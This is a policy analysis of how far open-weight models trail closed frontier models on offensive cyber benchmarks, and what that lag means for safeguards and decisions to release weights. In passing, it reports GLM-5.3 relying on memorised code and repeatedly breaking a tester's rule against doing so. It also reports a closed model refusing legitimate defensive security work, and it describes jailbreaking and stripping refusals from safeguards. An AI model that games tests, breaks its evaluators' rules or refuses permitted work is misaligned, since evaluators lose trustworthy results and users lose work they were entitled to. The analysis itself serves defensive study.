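Large models are expensive to run, so hosts often store each weight in fewer bits. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 750 billion weights, which take up 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. This rounding can make the model less capable. If testers run a more heavily compressed copy than attackers would use, the open model looks further behind than it is.

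CAISI ran the compressed, 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to use it for customers. CAISI reproduced the developer's scores, which would catch a serious fault but could miss a small one that matters in long tasks. If compression spoiled one step in a hundred, the score on a science test with one step per question would fall by about a point, which is within the margin of error. In a 32-step attack with no chance to recover, the same fault would end more than a quarter of the runs. Running some of the long tasks on both the full and compressed versions would be a better check. AISI didn't state in its July post which version of the weights it used.

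### Training for the test

If developers of open models train for public benchmarks more than developers of closed models do, open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

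Lag estimates for GLM-5.3 varied even more. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat two of the best closed models of the summer, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore had no lag on that test, but Barry put it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. An attacker benefits from a skill however the model acquired it, so this training makes the estimated lag wrong only if it raised the model's score by more than its skill.

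A model can also do well on a test by remembering the material in it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which models looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so remembering would make the lag look shorter only if open models rely on it more. Nobody has published that comparison.

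Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using code it remembers, and neither does a rule against it. When Irregular imposed such a rule in a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke it. Reading the transcripts reveals the problem, as does testing with material newer than the models. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports a test of eight models on a web application whose maintainers had fixed 15 flaws after the models' stated training cutoffs. Every model used the same software and had no internet access. The test is well designed but small, and it was run by a company that sells security testing. The models could also have seen the application's older code.

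### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can't distinguish between two models that both score near the top. On three mathematics competitions in CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 per cent and Mythos Preview 97.4. Matching the models on mathematics would give GLM-5.2 a lag of 2.3 months. On ExploitBench, which is much harder, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.

An easy test usually makes open models look closer, because the best closed models can't score much higher. But if the tester measures the lag from the first closed model to reach a high score, such as 97 per cent, the estimate may be too long, because that model could be a year old.

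The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. On the set where GLM-5.3 solved 4 of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved none, which doesn't show that they are equally good.

Faulty tasks can also lower the highest possible score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest benchmark reviews rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, with too little information to judge four others. If a test marks correct answers as wrong, even a perfect model scores below 100 per cent, so the best models may have reached that limit when they seem to have room to improve. A tester can look for this by reading the tasks that every strong model fails.

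### Models that existed before their release

The estimate measures the lag from a closed model's release date, but the developer had the model before then. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. This makes open models look closer to the true frontier than they are.

Developers of both open and closed models have their models before release, so the gap between developers differs from the published lag by the difference between those two periods. Suppose the published lag is four months, the closed model was ready three months before its release, and the open model was ready one month before its own. The open model's developer was then six months behind (4 + 3 − 1 = 6). The six-month figure is relevant to comparing companies or countries, but the published lag is the better guide for defenders,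 who could not use the closed model before its release.

Some releases are only partial. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Counting from the announcement on 7 April therefore overstates how long a company outside the programme has had to prepare.

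Outsiders can seldom find out when a developer finished a model. But AISI sometimes tests models before release, and could publish the date of its first test to show that the model existed by then. It also needs to check that its dates match the versions it tested. In December, it dated each model by its original release, although it had tested later versions of some models from before 2025. If a later version was better, the ability looks older than it is, which makes the estimated lag longer if the model is closed.

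### Which open model, and how close a match

On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The shorter lag is the relevant one for security, and the longer one is relevant to how American open-weight developers are doing.

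The gap also depends on the hardware available to run the open model. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla study that put the lag at 4.4 months for models on hosted services. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, advocates open models. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

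Testers also have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari. Chance could easily explain this difference, since its standard error is about ten attempts even if every attempt was independent. A tester who counts such a difference as a match would put GLM-5.3's lag at a little under five months, while one who requires an equal or higher score would say it had not caught up.

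Irregular's assessment of GLM-5.2 is even less precise. It placed the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, though with lower reliability. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from four to six months. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by deciding how close scores must be to count as a match before they see any results, and by publishing the scores alongside the match.

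### Safeguards during the test

CAISI tested closed models with their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off, although the public versions have them on. Testing this way measures what the models are able to do, which is what the lag is meant to compare, since anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. With safeguards on, refusals would lower the closed models' scores and make open models look closer.

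Ordinary users, however, get the public version and may find an older open model more useful. Pedhapati and colleagues complain that Anthropic's Fable blocks anything related to security, including their own defensive work.

The estimate can also overstate an open model's lag. CAISI left each model's trained refusals in place, but an attacker with the weights would remove them, so a model that refused many tasks would seem further behind than it is. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, so the effect is probably small for that model.

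The bigger danger is testing closed models inconsistently over time. If testers ran an older closed model with its safeguards on and a newer one with them off, the older one would look too weak. An open model might then match the newer one instead, and its estimated lag would be too short. Testers can guard against this by counting refusals for every model and stating which safeguards were active.

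### How a few tasks can move the lag

Suppose Opus 4.5 solves 35 tasks on a 70-task suite like AISI's, and Opus 4.6 solves 41. These scores are invented, but the release dates are real. An open model comes out on 16 June 2026, and the tester matches it to the closed model with the nearest score.

| Tasks the open model solves | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
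| 39 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| 37 | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| 35 | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

Going from 39 tasks to 37 adds 2.4 months to the lag, while going from 41 to 39 adds nothing.

The open model that solves 39 tasks trails Opus 4.6 by two, a gap that could be luck. If both models solve 33 tasks, Opus 4.6 alone solves eight and the open model alone solves six, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of tasks that only one model solves, which is √14, or 3.7 tasks. The 95 per cent interval then runs from about nine tasks in favour of Opus 4.6 to five in favour of the open model, which is wider than the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With this standard error, an open model exactly as good as Opus 4.6 would score closer to Opus 4.5 about one time in five.

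The standard error in AISI's December report measures the uncertainty in a single model's score, not in the difference between two models. AISI calculated it from the spread of success rates across tasks and did not use it to estimate the uncertainty in the lag in months.

AISI's formula also treats every task as independent. If the 70 tasks were really 35 pairs of near-duplicates, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times what the formula gives. The formula also leaves out any error that repeating the same test can't reveal, including error from the choice of prompts, token limit and hosting.

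The standard error is also unreliable at the extremes, because it is zero for a model that solves every task. For example, CAISI reports GPT-5.5's score on a set of 30 mathematics problems as 100 per cent, plus or minus zero. A model that fails one such problem in 20 on average would still solve all 30 about a fifth of the time.

Solving one more or one fewer task changes a model's expert-level score on AISI's suite by 12.5 points. To estimate an error range for the lag, a tester can resample the tasks at random many times, repeat the match each time, and report how often each closed model is the closest match.

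### A checklist for a new lag figure

1. Which open model and which closed model did the testers match, and what did each score?
2. Does the lag run from a full public release of the closed model to the day the open weights became available?
3. Are the tasks private, or newer than the models' training data?
4. How does the best current closed model score? If it is near the top, or if both matched models are near zero, the test can't measure the lag.
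5. What was the token limit, how did the testers count tokens, and were the models still improving when they reached it?
6. Did the testers run the open model at the precision its developer uses, and could they reproduce the developer's scores?
7. Did the open and closed models get similar tuning, and how often did each refuse?
8. Would two or three tasks more or fewer change the match? If so, read the lag as a range that covers both closed models.

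## What the lag means for safeguards on closed models

A lag estimate that passes these checks gives a rough idea of how long the safeguards on closed models can keep a new ability away from attackers. AISI calls this the preparation time. Its argument has four steps:

1. A closed model gains a new ability, such as finding flaws that earlier models missed.
2. Safeguards make it hard for attackers to use that ability, while defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
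3. An open-weight model gains the same ability. Anyone can remove its safeguards, so attackers now have the ability too.
4. The time between steps 1 and 3 is the lag, so the lag is the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI's July conclusion goes further than its data. AISI measured how long open models took to match closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, and said the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April 2026. It still concluded that defenders have a short window before "today's frontier cyber capabilities" may spread. If a large jump takes longer to match than ordinary progress, defenders have more than four to seven months to prepare for the most dangerous current skills.

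### When the lag equals the preparation time

The lag equals defenders' preparation time only if attackers start using open models promptly, safeguards on the closed models hold until then, and defenders have access to the closed models and use the time to prepare.

In its 2025 report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the National Cyber Security Centre judged it almost certain that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. That does not show how quickly they will do so. Running the strongest open models takes data-centre hardware or a company willing to host them, which may slow some criminals down. Each month that attackers take to switch adds a month to the preparation time, so in this respect the lag is a cautious estimate of that time.

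The second condition is much less certain to hold. AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested. DSIT reported that the expert time needed to do this rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, but only to about seven hours, far less than a lag of several months. Safeguards last longer than this in practice because developers can repair weaknesses and ban users, and because most attackers are less skilled than AISI's testers.

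An attacker also needs only one poorly protected model, and protection varies between companies, according to DSIT. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day and did about equally well on AISI's narrow tasks, so strong safeguards on one would have given defenders little extra time if the other had been easy to misuse. Researchers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. The time defenders have to prepare for an ability therefore depends on the weakest safeguards among the closed models that have it.

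Developers control defenders' access to closed models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Registration lets a developer loosen safeguards only for known defenders. Without it, the safeguards would also block defenders, who would then benefit little from the preparation time.

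Defenders with access may not use the time well. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that disputes in Washington and industry confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

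### How much refusals slowed the testers

AISI's argument assumes that an open model's safeguards add almost no delay once its weights are released. Results from three testers support this assumption for cyber.

| Tester | Model | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Occasional refusals, mainly in reverse engineering |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most |
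| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than the US models tested, less often than other Chinese models |
| SaferAI, in The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |

AISI wrote that safeguards had left its tests of open models "largely unimpeded".

CAISI's two cyber results don't contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of request. CAISI wrote the 30 requests to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose clearly, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when CAISI added a published jailbreak. The exploit-development tasks stated no such purpose, and much legitimate security work looks just like them. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

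Ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refuses one in ten such tasks would still have about a 35 per cent chance of refusing none of the ten. For a model that refuses one in four, the chance is only about 6 per cent, so the test is good evidence against frequent refusals.

Because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Even a perfect score on the 30 malicious requests would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

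With Anthropic's closed Opus 4.7, constant refusals kept SaferAI from completing its cyber tests. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". GLM-5.2 came out later and is less capable, but it may already be more useful to an attacker who can't get past the safeguards on Opus 4.7.

In biology, the refusal tests don't show how much time is left to prepare. SaferAI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 covers cyber and biology together, so it is only a rough guide for biology. GLM-5.2's record suggests that if an open model gained a dangerous biological skill, its refusals would not delay misuse for long.

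### Months of protection at different lags

A safeguard protects against misuse of an ability until the safeguard fails or an open model matches the ability, whichever comes first. If L is the lag and F is the number of months before the safeguard fails, then

months of protection = the smaller of L and F

The table applies this to lags of ten, seven and four months. Ten is the top of AISI's 2025 range, and seven and four are the ends of its July 2026 range. The last column covers a partial failure, where the safeguard stops only half of attackers after the second month, so each later month counts as half.

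| Lag | Safeguard holds throughout | Safeguard fails after two months | Safeguard stops half of attackers after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 months | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the safeguard fails completely after two months, defenders get two months whether open models trail by four months or ten. A developer in that position gains more from a better safeguard than from slowing open models down.

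However, a short lag limits how much protection a better safeguard can add. Making a safeguard last five months instead of two adds three months of protection when the lag is seven or ten months, but only two when the lag is four months. The last column is probably the most realistic, since a safeguard that takes an expert hours to jailbreak will stop only some attackers. In that column, cutting the lag from ten months to four halves the protection.

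Defenders also lose time setting up. Suppose a company needs two months to register for a closed model, connect it to its systems and train its staff. If the safeguard holds, the company then has eight useful months when the lag is ten months, five when it is seven and two when it is four. A 60 per cent fall in the lag, from ten months to four, therefore cuts the useful time by 75 per cent.

The best row to use depends on the model and the test. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, close to the middle row, while GLM-5.2's result on AISI's narrow tasks is close to the bottom one.

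### Are a few months worth the cost?

A safeguard on one company's model can't stop an attacker who downloads an equally capable model from elsewhere. One view is therefore that costly safeguards aren't worthwhile when open models catch up within months. Google DeepMind came close to this view in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities in its models. It said some protective measures have much less social value if developers don't apply them broadly.

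The arithmetic supports this view if a safeguard's cost is fixed. When a classifier costs the same to build whatever the lag, each month of protection costs two and a half times as much at a lag of four months as at a lag of ten. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Pedhapati and colleagues complained that Anthropic's Fable blocked their defensive work, and SaferAI, a safety group, could not complete a test on Opus 4.7.

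But much of the work on safeguards carries over to later models, because a developer can reuse its classifiers and what it learns from jailbreaks. Safeguards also help a developer see who is trying to misuse its service, which nobody can see when a model runs on a private machine. The view is most convincing for an older closed model that an open model has already matched, because strict safeguards then inconvenience defenders without denying attackers much.

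AISI and the NCSC, by contrast, think a few months are worth a lot if defenders can fix weaknesses first. The NCSC's Paul Chichester said that frontier models are finding vulnerabilities "before the adversary does", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He said the government was finding some that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover.

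The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes some of this work. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly hackathons in which teams worked with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, using frontier models to scan the government's public code. The organisers gave the teams access to the models, let them build their own tools, and each week built on the approaches that had worked best. They ran the sessions partly because a high benchmark score doesn't always mean a model can find and fix real flaws.

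How much each month of lag helps defenders depends on how fast they can fix flaws. Suppose an organisation's software contains 300 flaws that a new closed model can find, and its staff can fix 50 a month. They would need six months, so they would finish in time if the lag were seven or ten months. If it were four months, 100 flaws would remain for attackers with an open model to find. If AI also helped write the fixes and the staff could manage 100 a month, they would finish in three months, and a four-month lag would be enough. At 50 fixes a month, the last four months of a ten-month lag would not help with these flaws, because the staff would already have fixed them all.

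Defenders also keep an advantage after the first backlog is gone. As long as open models trail closed ones, a company can check each new piece of software before release with a better model than most attackers have.

Papadatos has the best reply to this view, arguing that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In the example above, a hospital that fixes 20 flaws a month would have 220 left after four months and 100 left after ten. For slow organisations, a window of months may be too short whatever its exact length.

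Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, disputes the assumption that open models mostly help attackers. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, and he argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. If Delangue is even partly right, the end of the preparation time does less harm than AISI's argument suggests, because defenders without access to closed models gain an ability on the same day as attackers.

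A third view is that safeguards are most valuable on abilities that no open model has. OpenAI and Anthropic's access restrictions fit this view, since both companies require registration only for their most capable models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable on cyber than the strongest closed US models. Kimi K3, a stronger open model, never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on about half the flaws. Safeguards that block closed models from doing this keep the ability from people who couldn't get it from an open model.

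On this view, a developer can also put its strictest protections on its newest models and relax them on older ones as open models catch up. But attackers don't always need the newest capabilities. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Weaker models could probably compromise many of those networks too.

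The second and third views are compatible, and the evidence on cyber supports both. Safeguards do the most good where no open model matches the closed one, and the months before one does are useful to organisations that can act quickly. The first view is right about closed models that open ones have already matched, provided that the test showing the match covers what attackers want to do.

### Clauses on rivals' releases

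Several AI companies have written a version of the first view into their safety frameworks, which commit them to safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. High is for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical is for models that could open up new ones.

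In the version of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another frontier developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Before it does so, OpenAI has to:

- confirm rigorously that this has happened
- judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
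- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

Other companies' 2025 policies were looser. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

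Meta's Frontier AI Framework reached a similar result without an exception, because its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A new model can hardly do so once an open model offers the same help. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

The shorter the lag, the sooner a company can invoke the clause. Suppose a company puts a closed model in its High category on the day of release. It has to keep its full safeguards for ten months before it can invoke the clause if an open model takes that long to match it, but only four months if the match comes then. Anthropic's 2025 wording could apply even sooner, because a rival four months behind may be "about to" pass a threshold soon after the closed model comes out.

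Open-weight releases also weaken OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The condition sets a meaningful minimum when the rival is another closed service with classifiers and monitoring, but almost any safeguard meets it when the rival is a downloadable model whose refusals anyone can remove. The main constraint is then the condition on overall risk.

An open model that matches a closed one on a test may still not satisfy that condition, because it may be harder to use. An attacker has to host it or find someone who will. Relaxing the safeguards on a popular closed service would give the same capability to many people who would never have gone to that trouble, so the overall risk could rise even though the capability was already available.

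The choice of test also affects when a company can claim a match. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 4.3 months old on AISI's narrow tasks and one 6.7 months old on the network attack. A company that relied on the narrow tasks could invoke its clause about two and a half months earlier than one that relied on the network attack.

An open model that reaches the High threshold may still be far behind the best closed models at that level, and further behind any at the Critical level. If a company then lowered its safeguards for the whole area, it would expose abilities that no open model has. It would be safer to lower them only for closed models that do no better than the open one on several tests, including long ones.

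The clauses also assume that a company can compare its safeguards with its rival's. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners got access first and had about two more weeks to prepare, but this protection ended when the weights came out.

### What the National Cyber Security Centre advises

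The British government had already begun urging companies to prepare for AI-driven attacks when AISI published its cyber estimate. In an open letter in April 2026, it recommended the same steps against these attacks as against ordinary ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. It advised boards to follow the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice. It also advised companies to sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service and get certified under Cyber Essentials, a scheme that covers protection against the most common attacks.

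In December 2026, after the Astra models solved Zero Energy, Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. His advice was to:

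- disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, and put the rest behind identity checks or a company VPN
- keep a record of what is exposed and who owns it
- fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days
- monitor continuously for signs of an attack
- plan how to isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running
- replace or take offline old systems that staff can't scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside
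- use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack

Most of this requires no access to a frontier model. A small company that can't register for access can still use the preparation time to remove an old server from the internet, which helps against attackers whatever model they use, if any. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice is new but said it has become more urgent.

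The NCSC also wants defenders to use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. Organisations with skilled staff and access to closed models are best placed to do this, so the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations may grow during the window.

The advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours only works once a fix is available to install. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built attacks from fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, so users could not have protected themselves by updating quickly. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and releasing the update by doing both at once, and they need to do so whether open models trail by four months or by seven.

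## Using the lag in decisions on releasing weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to judge the marginal risk before release. This requires comparing the model with the best open model. AISI's lag doesn't provide that comparison because it measures how far open models trail the best closed one.

### The marginal-risk test, step by step

1. **Name the harm and who might cause it.** A criminal gang breaking into a poorly defended company and an untrained person making a known virus are separate cases, because a model can be strong in one and weak in the other.
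2. **Find the best tool that person can already get.** This is usually the strongest downloadable model for the task that the person can afford to run, but it could also be a search engine or a badly protected closed model.
3. **Measure what the new model adds.** Test both models as an attacker would use them, with their refusals removed and the same effort spent on each.
4. **Weigh that addition against the benefits**, such as privacy and research.

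The last step is a judgement, because extra successful break-ins and better hospital software have no common unit.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 44 points below the leading US models but 8 points above GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on cyber. Anyone who cites the 44-point gap to show that the release is harmless is assuming that attackers can use the US models freely. An attacker who can't get past those models' safeguards would have been using GLM-5.2, so the release gives them a model that scores 8 points higher.

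Two of AISI's lags together can supply the missing distance. Each open model matches a closed model with a known release date, so

closed progress added = release date of the closed model the new open model matches − release date of the closed model the previous best open model matches

On the network attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, and Kimi K3 roughly matched Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Publishing Kimi K3 therefore gave everyone about 2.4 months of closed-model progress. This estimate is as coarse as the lags used to calculate it, because it can only change by the time between closed releases.

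A single lag doesn't show how much progress a release adds. Suppose a new open model trails the closed frontier by five months, so it matches a closed model released five months ago. If the previous best open model matched a closed model from six months ago, the release adds one month of progress. If it matched one from 17 months ago, the release adds 12.

GLM-5.3 is a real example of a release that added a lot of capability despite a longer lag. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's model page *GLM-5.3* gives the new model 54.4 per cent, against 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 therefore raised the best score among these downloadable models by 22 points, nearly three times as much as Kimi K3 had. Judged by lag alone, GLM-5.3 looks less worrying than GLM-5.2, because Barry put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, while GLM-5.2 was only 4.3 months behind on AISI's narrow tasks.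 The tests differ, so the lags are only roughly comparable.

A release also matters less if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.2, Moonshot's planned release of Kimi K3 would have made the same ability available about six weeks later. One company can reasonably make this argument about one release, but if every developer relies on it, each can justify releasing by pointing to the others, and nobody holds back.

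### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger of the two models to do as much harm as possible, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They argued that developers usually report how often the released version refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what attackers could turn it into.

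They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one this good from scratch. Their work had three parts:

- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on a graduate-level science test.
- **Biology.** They trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including finding mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory protocols.
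- **Cyber.** They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers compared the harm-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse. It beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the best of the open models, but often only by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and was slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols. It was clearly ahead only on a new test of troubleshooting experiments. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above R1-0528 with a browser.

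Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological ability and that its marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They also called the results noisy, since some error margins were several points wide.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers gave gpt-oss harmful training but not the other open models, which could probably have scored higher with it. That makes gpt-oss's addition look larger than it was, which is the safer error for a developer to make. But the researchers' simple software and small training sets may also have kept gpt-oss below its real maximum, which would make its addition look smaller.

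For cyber, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. Further training raised gpt-oss's score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it below o3. No model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. This comparison measures the distance to a closed model, so by the steps above it isn't a marginal-risk test. It still supported the release, because OpenAI judged o3 to be well below the High level on cyber, and so already considered a stronger model than gpt-oss tolerable.

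### What has changed since gpt-oss

That reasoning no longer holds for frontier cyber capabilities. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release because of its cyber abilities, so it is not reassuring that an open-weight model trails it by a few months. A lag behind a closed model is reassuring only if people would accept that closed model without its safeguards.

Open models have also become better at cyberattacks. In July 2026 Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack without help, whereas in OpenAI's tests a year earlier every model had failed on simulated networks unless it got hints. The networks were different, but the change is large. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

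A weakness of the test is that the marginal risk of a new open model falls as existing open models get stronger. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could push open models up to dangerous levels without any single release looking like a big step. In Z.ai's table, the best open score on ExploitBench rose from 24 to 32 to 54 in under three months. If each model is compared only with the one before, the gains are 8 and 22 points, and nobody has to justify the full 30-point rise. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with the best open model of, say, a year earlier, and by setting an absolute limit that doesn't depend on what rivals have published.

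### DeepSeek's policy uses both distances

In December 2026 DeepSeek published rules that depend on the distance to the best open model and on the distance to the frontier. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies to models it has not yet released:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
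|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A passed safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a written record showing enough margin below the company's red lines |

DeepSeek sorts models separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek must test candidates without the safeguards of its own online service. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was stricter because it also removed the refusals built into the model, as an attacker would.

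The tiers turn the marginal-risk test into a rule that a company can follow, but a model's tier can depend heavily on which benchmark is used. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored far above the other open models but well below Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 78, so DeepSeek's rules would have put GLM-5.3 in L2. On CyberGym, it scored slightly higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have put it in L3.

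Both reference points also move. An L2 model in 2027 could be more dangerous than an L3 model in 2026 because the frontier will have advanced. A shorter lag makes the rules stricter by narrowing the band between the best open model and the frontier. If the lag fell to zero, every model that beat the best open one would land in L3. DeepSeek would then face its hardest decisions most often when its own models were doing best. The committee that makes these decisions has at least seven members from the company's own teams, and it may invite outside experts.

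### Options between release and refusal

According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek can publish an L2 model in stages. If it can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. It judges website and API access separately from the release of weights, so it could sell access to a model without releasing its weights. Other companies have already used most of these options.

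Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported. The weights are now public, and the model page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six to seven months. At the earlier example's rate of 50 fixes a month, it allows time for about 25 fixes. A delay is more useful if the developer warns people during it, and Z.ai did alert organisations to weaknesses in their systems before the release, according to Ding and Anderson.

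Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before the planned release of its weights. In that time, UK AISI and CAISI tested it and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. They published these findings on 23 July, four days before the planned release. A developer that wants to learn from outside tests needs a longer gap than that and has to be willing to change its release plan.

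Developers can launch a model without releasing its weights. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded, did this with the latest version of its flagship in the autumn of 2026. But a company that has built its reputation on open weights loses some of its appeal to customers by doing so.

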